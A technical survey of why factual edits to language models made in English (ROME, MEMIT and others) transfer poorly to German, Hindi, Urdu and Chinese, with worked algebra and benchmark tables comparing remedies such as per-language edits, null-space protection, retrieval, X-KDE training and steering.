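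In Llama-3.1-8B, the average α for an English edit at layer 20 was 0.212 in German, 0.086 in Chinese, 0.025 in Hindi and 0.015 in Urdu. German reached about 0.4 near layer 12, while Hindi and Urdu stayed below 0.08 in every layer. Verma and colleagues suggest that word order explains the ranking, since English and Chinese usually put the verb before the object and Hindi and Urdu put it after. But German also spells most names the way English does, and four languages are too few to separate the effect of word order from the effects of script and amount of training text.

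Another problem is that, in a batch of 50 edits, the key for one subject also retrieves some of the residuals meant for the other 49. For MEMIT, Verma and colleagues divided the combined size of these unwanted contributions by that of the wanted ones. The ratio was 4 to 5 for German and 8 to 20 for Hindi and Urdu. With 49 unwanted contributions for each wanted one, a ratio of 7 (√49) means that a typical unwanted contribution is as large as the wanted one. At worst, then, a Hindi name retrieves the residual for an unrelated fact more strongly than its own.

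### Splitting the gap in two

Even if α were 1, the English residual might not be what the target language needs. Verma and colleagues therefore compare the English edit with one made directly in the target language. That native edit would have its own value, v₂, and its own residual, r₂ = v₂ − Wk₂. The comparison takes four steps:

1. After the English edit, the layer returns Wk₂ + αr₁ for the target-language key.
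2. After a native edit, it would return v₂, which equals Wk₂ + r₂.
3. The gap between the two is g = r₂ − αr₁.
4. Split r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it: r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥. The gap becomes g = (γ − α)r₁ + r⊥.

The two parts of g are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem. Dividing by the squared length of r₁ gives:

|g|² / |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |r⊥|² / |r₁|²

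The number γ is the strength at which the English residual would best match the native one, and α is the strength at which it arrives. The last term doesn't contain α. An English ROME edit can push only along r₁, so making it stronger can't supply any of r⊥.

The averages for English edits tested in German illustrate this. (They are only an illustration, because the formula holds for each fact separately and the square of an average isn't the average of the squares.) With α = 0.212, γ = 0.470 and an orthogonal part of 0.913 times the length of r₁, the squared gap is:

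(0.470 − 0.212)² + 0.913² = 0.067 + 0.834 = 0.900

The gap is the square root, about 0.95. It would be 1.03 if none of the English edit had carried over (α = 0), and 0.91 at the best possible strength (α = 0.470). Most of the distance to the native value therefore lies in directions that the English edit can't change.

### Making the keys more alike

Verma and colleagues tried to raise α by training the model to represent the same subject similarly in different languages. They used contrastive alignment on facts translated into several languages. For each fact, the training pulled together the model's internal vectors for the subject's name in two languages and pushed them away from the vectors for other subjects in the batch. It changed layers 16 to 25 and included ordinary text prediction to limit damage to the model's general abilities.

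In German, α rose fourfold to 0.858, γ rose slightly to 0.486, and the orthogonal part fell to 0.861. The squared gap became:

(0.486 − 0.858)² + 0.861² = 0.138 + 0.741 = 0.880

This makes the gap about 0.94, almost the same as before. The English residual previously arrived too weakly by 0.258 and now arrives too strongly by 0.372. The small improvement comes entirely from the orthogonal part. If that part had stayed at 0.913, the gap would have grown to 0.99.

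The table shows the same calculation for all four languages and compares the gap with the model's behaviour. It covers English ROME edits at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, before and after alignment. The odds are for the new answer against the old one.

| Target | α | Relative gap | Edit multiplies odds by | New answer preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 1.46 → 3.25 | 72.62 → 61.17 |
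| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.92 → 1.02 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 49.61 → 50.19 |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 1.06 | 46.70 → 59.22 |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 33.59 → 39.51 |

The last two columns show that the German edit had a larger effect after alignment, yet the model preferred the new answer less often. This can happen if the extra training made the model favor the old answer more strongly before any edit. Suppose the original model gave the old German answer 1.4 times the probability of the new one. An edit that multiplies the odds in favor of the new answer by 1.46 would make it slightly more likely than the old one. If the aligned model gave the old answer 4 times the probability of the new one, multiplying those odds by 3.25 would not be enough.

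The rise in Chinese probably has a similar cause. English edits lowered the odds of the new Chinese answer on average in both models, so the edits are unlikely to explain why the model preferred that answer more often after alignment. Measuring how much of each change came from alignment would require both models' pre-edit scores, which are unpublished.

The odds are better evidence about transfer because they compare each model with itself. In the aligned model, an English edit multiplied the odds by 4.27 in English. German received 86 per cent of the residual and, on a logarithmic scale, 81 per cent of the English effect. Hindi received 62 per cent of the residual but none of the effect. Urdu and Chinese also received more than half of the residual but benefited little or not at all. The keys were therefore no longer the main obstacle in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The most likely explanation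 is that the English value promotes the English wording of the answer, which is often the same in German but never in Hindi.

Alignment also lowered accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 4 to 8 percentage points in every language, from scores of only 42 to 50 per cent. In Gemma-3-4B, ROME edits did worse after alignment in 14 of the 15 combinations of language and layer. Longer training did not help, and by the fifth pass through the data, Gemma's perplexity on Urdu text had risen from about 15 to nearly 300.

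### How much of the mismatch comes from language

A badly chosen layer could inflate the orthogonal part. To check this, Verma and colleagues tried seven layers for each of 82 facts and kept the one that gave the smallest orthogonal part. This lowered the average from 0.86–0.93, depending on the language, to 0.77–0.80. The best layer varied widely, and for Hindi the most common one was best for only 27 of the 82 facts.

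Even this improvement is an overestimate. An editor working only from English couldn't choose the layer this way, because the choice requires the target-language residual. Picking the lowest of seven noisy measurements would also lower the average even if no layer were better than the others. The choice of layer therefore doesn't explain most of the mismatch.

Another comparison casts more doubt on whether language is the main cause. For 21 facts, Verma and colleagues compared the residual for an English sentence with residuals for other ways of expressing the same fact, including an English paraphrase and a reversed English sentence ("Y is the capital of X" instead of "The capital of X is Y").

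| Other version of the fact | γ | Orthogonal part |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.556 | 0.718 |
| English, reversed | 0.522 | 0.829 |
| German | 0.591 | 0.826 |
| Urdu | 0.190 | 0.920 |
| Hindi | 0.229 | 0.941 |
| Chinese | 0.400 | 1.031 |

Rewording a sentence in English produces an orthogonal part of 0.718, and translating it into German produces no more mismatch than reversing it in English. The three more distant languages add about 0.25 on average compared with the paraphrase. But most of the orthogonal part in every language would probably occur without any change of language.

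The paraphrase result also shows that a large gap needn't prevent an edit from working. ROME builds its key from the subject's name, which a paraphrase keeps, so α should be close to 1. The formula then gives:

√((0.556 − 1)² + 0.718²) = 0.84

Edits often carry over to paraphrases, although an edit that narrows the gap only to 0.84, from 0.91 without any edit, sounds like a failure. Meng and colleagues found that after 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J, an older English model with 6 billion parameters, gave the new answer to 97 per cent of the edited questions and 90 per cent of the paraphrases.

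One reason is that many different values can lead to the same answer. The search for v₂ finds one of them, and the gap is the distance to that one. AlphaEdit's English edits changed German answers much more than its German edits did, so the native value isn't always the best target.

Across layers 12 to 24, the rank correlation between the relative gap and the transfer penalty (how far the English edit lags behind a native one) was between 0.11 and 0.22 for the four languages. These correlations are too large to be chance, but even the highest explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in ranks. Verma and colleagues also derive an approximate upper limit on the penalty from the size of the gap. A small gap should therefore mean a small penalty, but a large one may still do little harm because it may lie in directions that hardly affect the answer.

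### Predicting the native residual from the English one

The orthogonal part would matter less if some rule turned every English residual into its Chinese counterpart, because an editor could then apply the rule to r₁ and would not need a Chinese version of the edit. Verma and colleagues looked for such a rule with linear regression, a small neural network and a method that averages the most similar known examples. At layer 20, the best of the three explained 3.6 per cent of the variance of the residuals for German, 2.8 per cent for Chinese, 1.2 per cent for Hindi and 0.8 per cent for Urdu. The highest figure at any layer tested was 8.4 per cent, for German at layer 28.

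They turn this into a lower bound on the gap that a corrected edit would leave. For any rule f that takes only the English residual as input:

average of |r₂ − αf(r₁)|² ≥ η × (variance of r₂)

Here η is the share of the variance of r₂ that no function of r₁ and α can predict. If η is close to 1, no such function can do much better than using the same average residual for every fact.

The bound applies only to rules of this kind, not to methods that also use the subject's key, the wording of the question, the name of the target language or a translation of the new answer. It limits the distance between internal vectors, so it doesn't show that the model must give the wrong answer. The value of η is also uncertain, because the results show only what three predictors missed, and a better one might find more.

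The German averages suggest that the predictors may have missed something. The part of r₂ along r₁ accounts for 21 per cent of r₂'s squared length (0.470² / (0.470² + 0.913²)). Multiplying r₁ by 0.47 would capture that part, yet the trained predictors explained only 3.6 per cent of the variance.

Much of the overlap may be the same for every fact. Such overlap doesn't raise the variance score, which compares a predictor's performance with that of always guessing the average residual. The predictors also used residuals compressed from 4,096 coordinates to at most 100, which may have removed details specific to each fact. Overlap shared by all facts would strengthen the case that English residuals contain little information about individual facts in German, while detail lost in compression would weaken it.

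### Weight changes at right angles

Hu and colleagues supported their claim that Chinese and English edits are independent by comparing the weight changes that MEMIT made to layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, with each change flattened into a vector. For batches of 1 to 1,000 facts, the cosine similarity between the Chinese and English changes was only 0.027 to 0.042. The change from editing both languages together closely matched the sum of the separate changes, with a cosine similarity above 0.976. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model stores multilingual knowledge in separate subspaces.

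But the algebra of these editors can produce both results even if the model stores each fact only once. For a single fact, the ROME update is a multiple of r₁qᵀ. The similarity between two such matrices is a product:

cosine of the two updates = (cosine of r₁ and r₂) × (cosine of q₁ and q₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the adjusted keys for the two languages. If their similarity is 0.03, the similarity of the updates can't exceed 0.03, even if the residuals are identical. Two English names for the same subject, such as "Holland" and "the Netherlands", might also produce nearly orthogonal updates. Hu and colleagues report no such comparison, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the difference is due to language.

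The additivity has a similarly simple explanation. MEMIT calculates its change to a layer as:

ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of all the facts in the batch, and the columns of R are their residuals. The product RKᵀ is a sum with one term per fact, so combining a Chinese batch with an English one adds their terms. Combining them also changes the inverse, but usually not by much, because MEMIT gives C a large weight to protect existing facts. A batch of English facts about rivers and a batch of English facts about footballers would probably add in the same way.

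This additivity isn't entirely automatic, because MEMIT edits its layers in order and recalculates the change still needed after each one. If the English edits had already made part of the change the Chinese edits required, the combined change would have been smaller than the sum. The additivity is therefore consistent with the poor transfer in Hu and colleagues' test scores, but it doesn't show where the model stores its facts.

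### Whether separate edits mean separate facts

An edit's direction also depends on the words of the answer. To change a capital to Vienna in English, ROME searches for a value vector that makes "Vienna" more probable. For the Chinese edit, it searches separately for a vector that makes the Chinese name more probable. The two vectors could be quite different even if the model has a single concept of Vienna, because the search can settle on any vector that produces the right tokens, whether or not it does so through that concept.

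Answer tokens can't be the only cause, since the English paraphrases had the same answer as the original sentences and their residuals still differed from the originals'. A useful control would repeat the search for the same English sentence with different random texts in front of it, to show how much two residuals differ when the fact, wording and language stay the same.

There is also direct evidence that a successful edit doesn't reveal where a fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing to find the layers that carried each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They then edited the facts with ROME at nine layers. At every layer except the last, the edits achieved on average over 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, although tracing had placed many of the facts in layers other than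 the one edited.

The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that other layers have contributed. Their experiments used only English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. If the explanation also holds in multilingual models, nearly orthogonal edits in Chinese and English may be two ways of overriding the same stored fact.

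In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied fact recall in three multilingual models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters (XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5), without editing any weights. Using only facts that the model already recalled correctly, they copied the vector at the last token of an English prompt into a prompt in another language, one layer at a time.

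In one test on XGLM and EuroLLM, a vector from the English prompt "France's capital is" was copied into a Spanish prompt asking for France's official language. When the vector was copied at some middle layers, the model answered with the Spanish name for Paris. At those layers, the vector changed the question to one about the capital but didn't yet specify that the answer should be in English.

In another test, the Spanish prompt asked for the capital of Germany. Copying the English vector from a somewhat later layer often made the model answer "Berlin" in its English spelling. The vector supplied both the relation and the output language, but the model still took the country from the Spanish prompt, so an English request could use the Spanish representation of Germany. Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent subjects and relations largely independently of language, but that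 the final step of extracting the answer depends on the language. In mT5, which has a different architecture, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time, so the researchers couldn't separate them.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes a related sequence in which models recall a fact through an English-centred mechanism, then convert it to the output language in the late layers. If so, an English edit could fail in Chinese because its value promotes the English word directly, without changing the intermediate result that the model would convert into Chinese.

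A model can share subject representations across languages and still have an α of 0.015 in Urdu. Suppose the English key for a country is (1, 3, 0) and the Urdu key is (1, 0, 3), where the first coordinate identifies the country and the other two depend on the language. If ordinary keys use all three directions equally, α is 1/10. A later part of the model that uses just the first coordinate would get the same information from both keys. ROME ties its edit to the whole key, including the parts that don't matter for recalling the fact in another language.

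The last stage of recall also differs between languages. In XGLM and EuroLLM, late feed-forward layers helped extract the answer in most languages, whereas in English attention did most of the extraction. ROME changes one feed-forward layer, usually chosen because it works well for English, and doesn't change the late layers that produce the Chinese or Russian word. Fierro and colleagues therefore recommend that editing methods also target the later feed-forward layers.

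## Methods for making a correction hold in every language

When an editing method uses only one English question and answer, the correction seldom transfers to Chinese. Researchers have tried several ways to make it transfer, most of which require some resource from each target language.

| Approach | What it adds | What it needs in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| Editing in several languages | A separate edit for each language | A translation of every new fact |
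| Choosing shared neurons | A place in the network that several languages use | Factual text, and the subject's name |
| Retrieval | A list of new facts outside the model | Text for training the search tool |
| Training the model to apply edits | Practice at reading a fact in one language and answering in another | Training examples, though other languages also benefit |
| Steering | A vector that moves processing from one language towards another | A set of parallel questions |

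### One edit per language

The most direct remedy is to translate the new fact and edit the model in both languages. Hu and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts, which made a mixed batch of 2,000 edits. These are the token accuracies for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, with the share of unrelated Chinese answers that stayed the same:

| Edits | Asked in Chinese (%) | Asked in English (%) | Unrelated Chinese answers unchanged (%) |
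|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese only | 63.2 | 19.6 | 65.2 |
| English only | 44.4 | 75.5 | 88.7 |
| Both | 63.2 | 72.7 | 63.4 |

The mixed batch works about as well in each language as a batch in that language alone. This is to be expected, because the two weight changes are nearly additive in this model.

Combining edits in two languages can also carry over the damage done by one set. In Mistral-7B, Chinese edits had badly damaged the model's Chinese, and adding English edits did not repair it. The score on Chinese questions stayed at about 7 per cent. With AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, adding the Chinese edits cut the score on English questions from 65.0 to 19.6 per cent, so a developer who adds a second language as a precaution can make results in the first much worse.

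Mixed edits worked better in small batches. With ten facts, they scored 94 per cent in Chinese, compared with 73 per cent for Chinese edits alone, and they also did better in English. The two languages might have reinforced each other, but ten facts are too few to tell. With 100 facts, mixed edits were 3 points ahead in Chinese and slightly behind in English.

Editing each fact separately in every language multiplies the number of edits by the number of languages. A thousand corrections in 50 languages would need 50,000 edits, five times as many as in Meng and colleagues' large test of MEMIT, and someone would have to translate and check them all.

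### Protecting earlier edits from later ones

Developers would normally add corrections over time, so an edit made in Chinese today may damage one made in English last month. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, propose a method called LangEdit to prevent this. It repeats four steps for each batch:

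1. Record the keys of all the facts edited so far, together with keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts that represent what the model already knows.
2. Find the directions that these keys do not use, which together form their null space.
3. Compute the new weight change so that it responds only to the part of a key that lies in the null space.
4. Add the new keys to the record.

An old key has no component in the null space, so the layer returns the same value for it as before. For example, suppose the earlier English keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the new Chinese key is (1, 0, 2). The English keys leave only the third direction unused, and the Chinese key's component in that direction is (0, 0, 2). If the Chinese edit must add a residual r to the layer's output, the weight change is r(0, 0, 2)ᵀ/4. This change adds r × (2 × 2)/4 = r to the output for the Chinese key and nothing to the outputs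 for the English keys.

AlphaEdit uses a similar projection to protect the model's original knowledge. LangEdit also protects each new batch of edits. It keeps a running average of kkᵀ instead of storing every key. This average contains the information LangEdit needs and stays the same size however many edits a developer makes.

A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 coordinates, and 100,000 Wikipedia keys could easily use every direction at least slightly, leaving none completely free. In that case, the method has to treat barely used directions as free, so the protection is approximate, although the paper's abstract describes it as a mathematical guarantee.

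Sun and colleagues tested LangEdit on three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They made up to 2,400 edits in sequence, 100 at a time, in English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese. LangEdit's largest gains over earlier editors were 2.20 points in editing accuracy and 5.65 points on tests of general multilingual ability, such as XNLI and name recognition.

LangEdit preserves existing edits but does not spread them to other languages. The better the projection works, the less a Chinese edit can affect the stored English keys, so every language still needs its own edit. The method also depends on languages being somewhat separate. If a subject had the same key in English and Chinese, the English edit would leave no direction available for the Chinese one.

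### Editing through shared neurons

If some neurons help recall facts in every language, a change made through them might reach all the languages at once. *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) describes a search for such neurons in the feed-forward layers of two multilingual models. The researchers ran factual sentences in each language through the models and kept only the neurons that responded in every language. These shared neurons were most common in the middle layers and the last layer. To edit a fact, their method uses the subject's name in all the languages concerned to find the shared neurons for it, then makes the change through them.

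*MEMLA* (2024) edits facts with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, formed by multiplying two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 14,336 weight matrix and a width of 8, that means training about 147,000 numbers instead of 59 million. A mask limits the correction to neurons that the method has linked to the fact. In tests covering 12 languages, models edited this way did better on multi-hop questions than models edited in other ways, and lost less general ability than models edited with ROME.

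Fewer neurons meet the requirement of appearing on every list as languages are added. If each further language independently kept 80 per cent of the neurons on the English list, about 9 per cent would remain after 11 more languages. The overlap is probably smallest for low-resource languages, where it matters most, since Liang and colleagues found that these languages tended to share fewer safety neurons with English.

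Hase and colleagues showed that the layers that seem to carry a fact are a poor guide to where an edit will work. The same may be true of neurons, so the selection is only worthwhile if editing the chosen neurons works better than editing an equal number of others.

### Looking the fact up

A developer can also leave the weights alone and give the model the new fact when someone asks about it. IKE does this by always putting a fact in the prompt, which damages answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Haddow and Birch (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing*, added a search step. Their system, ReMaKE, works as follows:

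1. The developer writes the new fact in one language, for example a Spanish question and answer that give Munich as the birthplace of Henning Löhlein. (This is deliberately false, as he was born in Bonn.)
2. When a user asks an English question, a small classifier compares it with every fact on the list.
3. If the best match seems related, the system puts that fact before the question. Otherwise the model receives the question alone.

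The prompt can also contain worked examples. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave the exact new answer after edits in English, in per cent:

| Method | English | German | Russian | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 68.9 | 16.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 51.5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| ReMaKE, no examples | 96.4 | 64.9 | 27.7 | 25.4 | 5.9 |
| ReMaKE, examples in one language | 100.0 | 57.9 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 5.7 |
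| ReMaKE, bilingual examples | 100.0 | 81.7 | 62.6 | 54.8 | 32.4 |

The unedited model gave the new answer less than 2 per cent of the time in every language, so these scores need little adjustment, unlike many scores for edits.

All three versions of ReMaKE search the same way, so the differences in their scores come from the prompt. Examples that show the same question and answer in two languages more than doubled the Russian and Chinese scores. Examples in a single language lowered scores in the four target languages shown, perhaps because they make the model more likely to answer in the language of the edit.

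The classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time on its own test set, so most of the failures in Thai probably happened after the search, when the model had the English fact in its prompt and had to answer in Thai. Some of these may be correct answers that exact match rejected because the model spelled a name differently from the machine translation.

The search also protects unrelated answers. IKE left fewer than 6 per cent of them unchanged in every language except English, while ReMaKE left at least 93 per cent unchanged.

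ReMaKE needs no translation of the new fact, but its classifier was trained on 10,000 translated questions covering all 12 test languages. The classifier also processes the user's question together with each stored fact separately. This is manageable for the 743 facts in the test, but 100,000 facts would require 100,000 runs per question. Wang, Haddow and Birch suggest replacing the classifier with a faster search.

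### Near misses in the search

The CLEVER-CKE system of Khandelwal and colleagues uses a search that scales better, comparing the question's vector with those of the stored facts, which it can compute in advance. Like MeLLo-CL, it looks up a fact for each step of a multi-hop question, but the model uses the closest fact only if it is similar enough, and otherwise answers from its own knowledge.

Earlier search tools often chose facts that merely shared words with the question. Asked about the head of state of the United States, one of them returned a fact about Mongolia's. To prevent this, Khandelwal and colleagues made false neighbours for each fact by changing its subject, its object or both. They then trained the search tool to reduce:

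max(d(fact, translation) − d(fact, false neighbour) + margin, 0)

Here d is the distance between two vectors. If the translation is 0.8 away, the false neighbour is 0.5 away and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the translation is closer than the false neighbour by at least the margin. Another part of the training pulls English questions towards the facts that answer them, whichever language those facts are in.

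The new system helped most with questions about real changes over time. Llama 2 7B answered 40.6 per cent of them correctly, up from 26.5 per cent with MeLLo-CL, and got both the answer and the intermediate steps right on 30.0 per cent, up from 3.0 per cent. On questions about invented changes, correct answers rose only from 10.6 to 13.2 per cent.

In a small validation test, the full training raised accuracy from 28 to 62 per cent for facts stored in German, but lowered it from 16 to 12 per cent for facts stored in Hindi. A search tool trained on English and one other language did better on average than one trained on all eight languages. Because the questions and the model's reasoning were always in English, the problem that ReMaKE had in Thai never arose.

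### Training a model to use an edit in another language

In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) present X-KDE, which, like ReMaKE, supplies the new fact in the prompt. X-KDE trains the model to use that fact, whereas ReMaKE relies on worked examples to show it how.

In the first stage, the model sees an edit in one language and a question in another, and learns to answer in the language of the question. For example, an English edit that changes the governing party from the Conservatives to Labour might be paired with a Chinese question about which party governs. Other questions are unrelated to the edit, so the model also learns when to ignore it. The training set has nearly 300,000 examples, all in English or Chinese.

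After this stage the model may still give the right answer in the wrong form, for instance the year "2006" without the character that Chinese adds for "year". The second stage uses ORPO, a training method that compares a good answer with a flawed one. It turns each answer's probability P into odds, P/(1 − P), and divides the good answer's odds by the flawed one's to get a ratio R. The loss is:

−log(R / (1 + R))

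If the good answer has a probability of 0.5 and the flawed one 0.2, the odds are 1 and 0.25, R is 4 and the loss is 0.22. Raising the good answer's probability to 0.8 makes R 16 and cuts the loss to 0.06. ORPO adds a multiple of this loss to the ordinary training loss. The first stage alone raised the average score for English edits from 62.4 to 88.1, and the second stage brought it to 91.0.

The main comparison is with LTE, an earlier method that also trains a model to use edits in its prompt. These are F1 scores for Llama 2 7B Chat after English edits:

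| Method | Chinese reliability | Chinese portability | English portability | Average of all eight measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 49.9 | 51.8 | 58.9 | 73.4 |
| IKE | 67.8 | 59.0 | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| LTE | 76.9 | 67.5 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| X-KDE | 94.8 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 91.0 |

X-KDE scores 6.76 points higher than LTE on average. This understates the gain in Chinese, where reliability rose by 18 points, because the average includes English scores that are close to 100 for both methods. The absolute scores are less impressive than they look, because ROME gets an F1 score of about 50 in Chinese even though its edits produced the exact Chinese answer only 1 per cent of the time in the ReMaKE test.

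The cross-lingual examples seem to explain the whole gain. When Wu and colleagues report results for X-KDE without those examples, all eight scores are identical to LTE's.

Some of the gain may come from a general improvement in the model's Chinese. Its score on a Chinese common-sense test unrelated to editing rose from 5 to 45 per cent after the training, although it lost about 5 points on two English common-sense tests. In Qwen2.5-7B, which was better at Chinese to begin with, X-KDE still improved Chinese reliability from 74 to 90, but portability only from 61.9 to 62.6. The 10-point gain in portability may therefore depend on starting with a model that is weak in Chinese.

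X-KDE also works in languages missing from its training examples. In a test of English edits across 12 languages, its reliability averaged 90.2, compared with 79.4 for LTE. In Thai, which was not in X-KDE's training examples, the scores were 89.7 and 62.0, though the underlying model had presumably seen some Thai. X-KDE was less reliable at reasoning from a new fact than at repeating it, with an average portability of 60.7, compared with 62.0 for LTE. Its portability was higher than LTE's in Chinese, Thai and Russian and lower in the other nine languages.

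Training X-KDE on the English part of the data took 10 to 15 hours, but after that, each new fact requires only a list entry and a search. In tests with up to 1,000 edits, X-KDE lost accuracy more slowly than the other methods, while MEMIT's performance dropped sharply after about ten successive edits.

### Moving the model's processing towards English

Here, steering is meant to help a model use knowledge it already has in one language when it answers in another. It adds no new facts, so it could spread a correction only if an English edit had already changed the model's knowledge in English. The experiments below all use unedited models, so they don't test this.

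Lim and colleagues computed a vector for each language from 50 multiple-choice questions and their English versions. Each vector was the average last-token activation for the English versions minus the average for the target-language versions, so it pointed towards English.

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations for new target-language questions made the smallest Gemma 2 model more accurate and brought its answers closer to its English ones. Multiplying the vector by 2 to 3 gave the highest accuracy. Subtracting it lowered accuracy, which suggests that the direction matters. On the reading test, the largest gains were in Latin-script languages in which the model had done badly.

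The benefit shrank in larger models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the largest Qwen model in the experiment, steering could bring answers closer to the English ones but make them less accurate. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have less room to improve, or that the difference between languages inside them is no longer a simple shift. Each vector was also specific to one language and one test, so each new language or test requires more vectors.

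### Is language a simple offset?

If the difference between English and another language were just a fixed vector, adding that vector to English text should have the same effect as translating it. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* tests this directly by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked maths examples in English, followed by a question in another language, and adding a vector for that language to the activations of the English examples. This is the opposite direction from Lim and colleagues' vectors.

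Average accuracy over 12 languages was 61.0 per cent with plain English examples, 65.9 with the vector and 68.2 with examples in the target language. The vector closed about two thirds of the gap between English and target-language examples. But a random vector reached 62.4 in the same experiment, so the improvement that can be attributed to language is only about half of the gap.

The fraction varied widely. In Galician, the vector raised accuracy from 64.3 to 73.8, not far from the 77.4 with Galician examples. In Basque, it raised accuracy from 32.1 to 36.9, while Basque examples gave 52.4. (The scores imply only 84 test questions per language, so single results are imprecise.)

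Other results also suggest that the vectors represent language rather than the task. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors computed from XNLI raised maths accuracy from 73.6 to 77.0 per cent, slightly more than vectors computed from maths problems did. A simple offset thus seems to be a useful but incomplete approximation for some languages.

Asking the model to first translate the examples worked as well as steering, at 66.1 per cent, but required about 324 extra tokens per question. A developer who can accept the extra tokens may not need the vectors.

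### Steering, prompting and preference training compared

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the facts had more than one valid answer, such as the citizenship of the chess player Boris Spassky, so the model's answers in two languages could differ without either being wrong.

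Manev compared three methods:

- *Prompting* told the model to take the perspective of a typical person who was born, grew up and lives in the country concerned.
- *Steering* added a vector computed from pairs of answers, one preferred in English and the other in the target language.
- *Preference training* used DPO, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, on the same pairs. It changed only a small LoRA correction.

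Manev measured agreement by sampling each answer repeatedly and computing the distance between the English and target-language distributions. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The table uses the answer-pairing method that gave the most reliable results.

| Measure | Unchanged model | Prompting | Steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
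| Distance from German answers | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Distance from Spanish answers | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |
| Distance from Bulgarian answers | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |

The differences between the methods are small, and each language had only about 25 test subjects. In Spanish, none of the three improvements was statistically significant.

The side effects differed much more. On facts that needed no correction, steering changed the distance by 0.0181 on average, compared with 0.0034 for prompting and 0.0019 for DPO. On average, steering moved these answers further from the target language. Steering also needed a search over 48 layers and 15 strengths, and the best settings had little in common. One German vector worked best in layer 40 at a strength of 25, and the corresponding Bulgarian one in layer 46 at a strength of 5.

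Manev also wrote 50 everyday scenarios per country, such as what to do with empty plastic bottles, which people in Germany return to the shop for a deposit. Prompting raised the share of locally typical choices from 33 to 86 per cent, while steering and DPO left it at about 33. The prompt specified the country, whereas the vectors came from answers about particular facts, which makes the difference less surprising. The result still shows that the model had already learned the local customs and that prompting was enough to make it use them.

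### When English is wrong or the fact is local

If a method made every answer in a target language match the English one, accuracy in that language would equal English accuracy. A model that scored 80 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Swahili would gain 30 points in Swahili. But on questions about Tanzania, the model might score 50 per cent in English and 60 per cent in Swahili, and matching the English answers would then lower its Swahili score by 10 points. Lim and colleagues themselves warn that English-centred methods could reinforce cultural and linguistic biases if developers use them for more than reasoning tasks.

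An English error would spread in the same way. X-KDE and ReMaKE can both use a correction written in a language other than English, but the results are often weaker. X-KDE's average reliability over the 12 languages was 84.5 after Chinese edits, compared with 90.2 after English ones.

Some questions have no single answer that is correct in every country. The emergency number is 911 in Mexico and 112 in Spain, so even a correction that applied only in Spanish would be wrong for one of them. With separate edits for each language, a model can give different new answers to the same question in English and Chinese, as Hu and colleagues show. But the emergency number depends on the country, which none of these editors takes as an input.

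A list of facts outside the model could store the country with each entry, and the search could then take the user's location into account. Existing tests provide little evidence of how well this would work. The ReMaKE test set excludes questions with conflicting answers, and Khandelwal and colleagues note that the edits in their benchmark mostly concern the English-speaking world.
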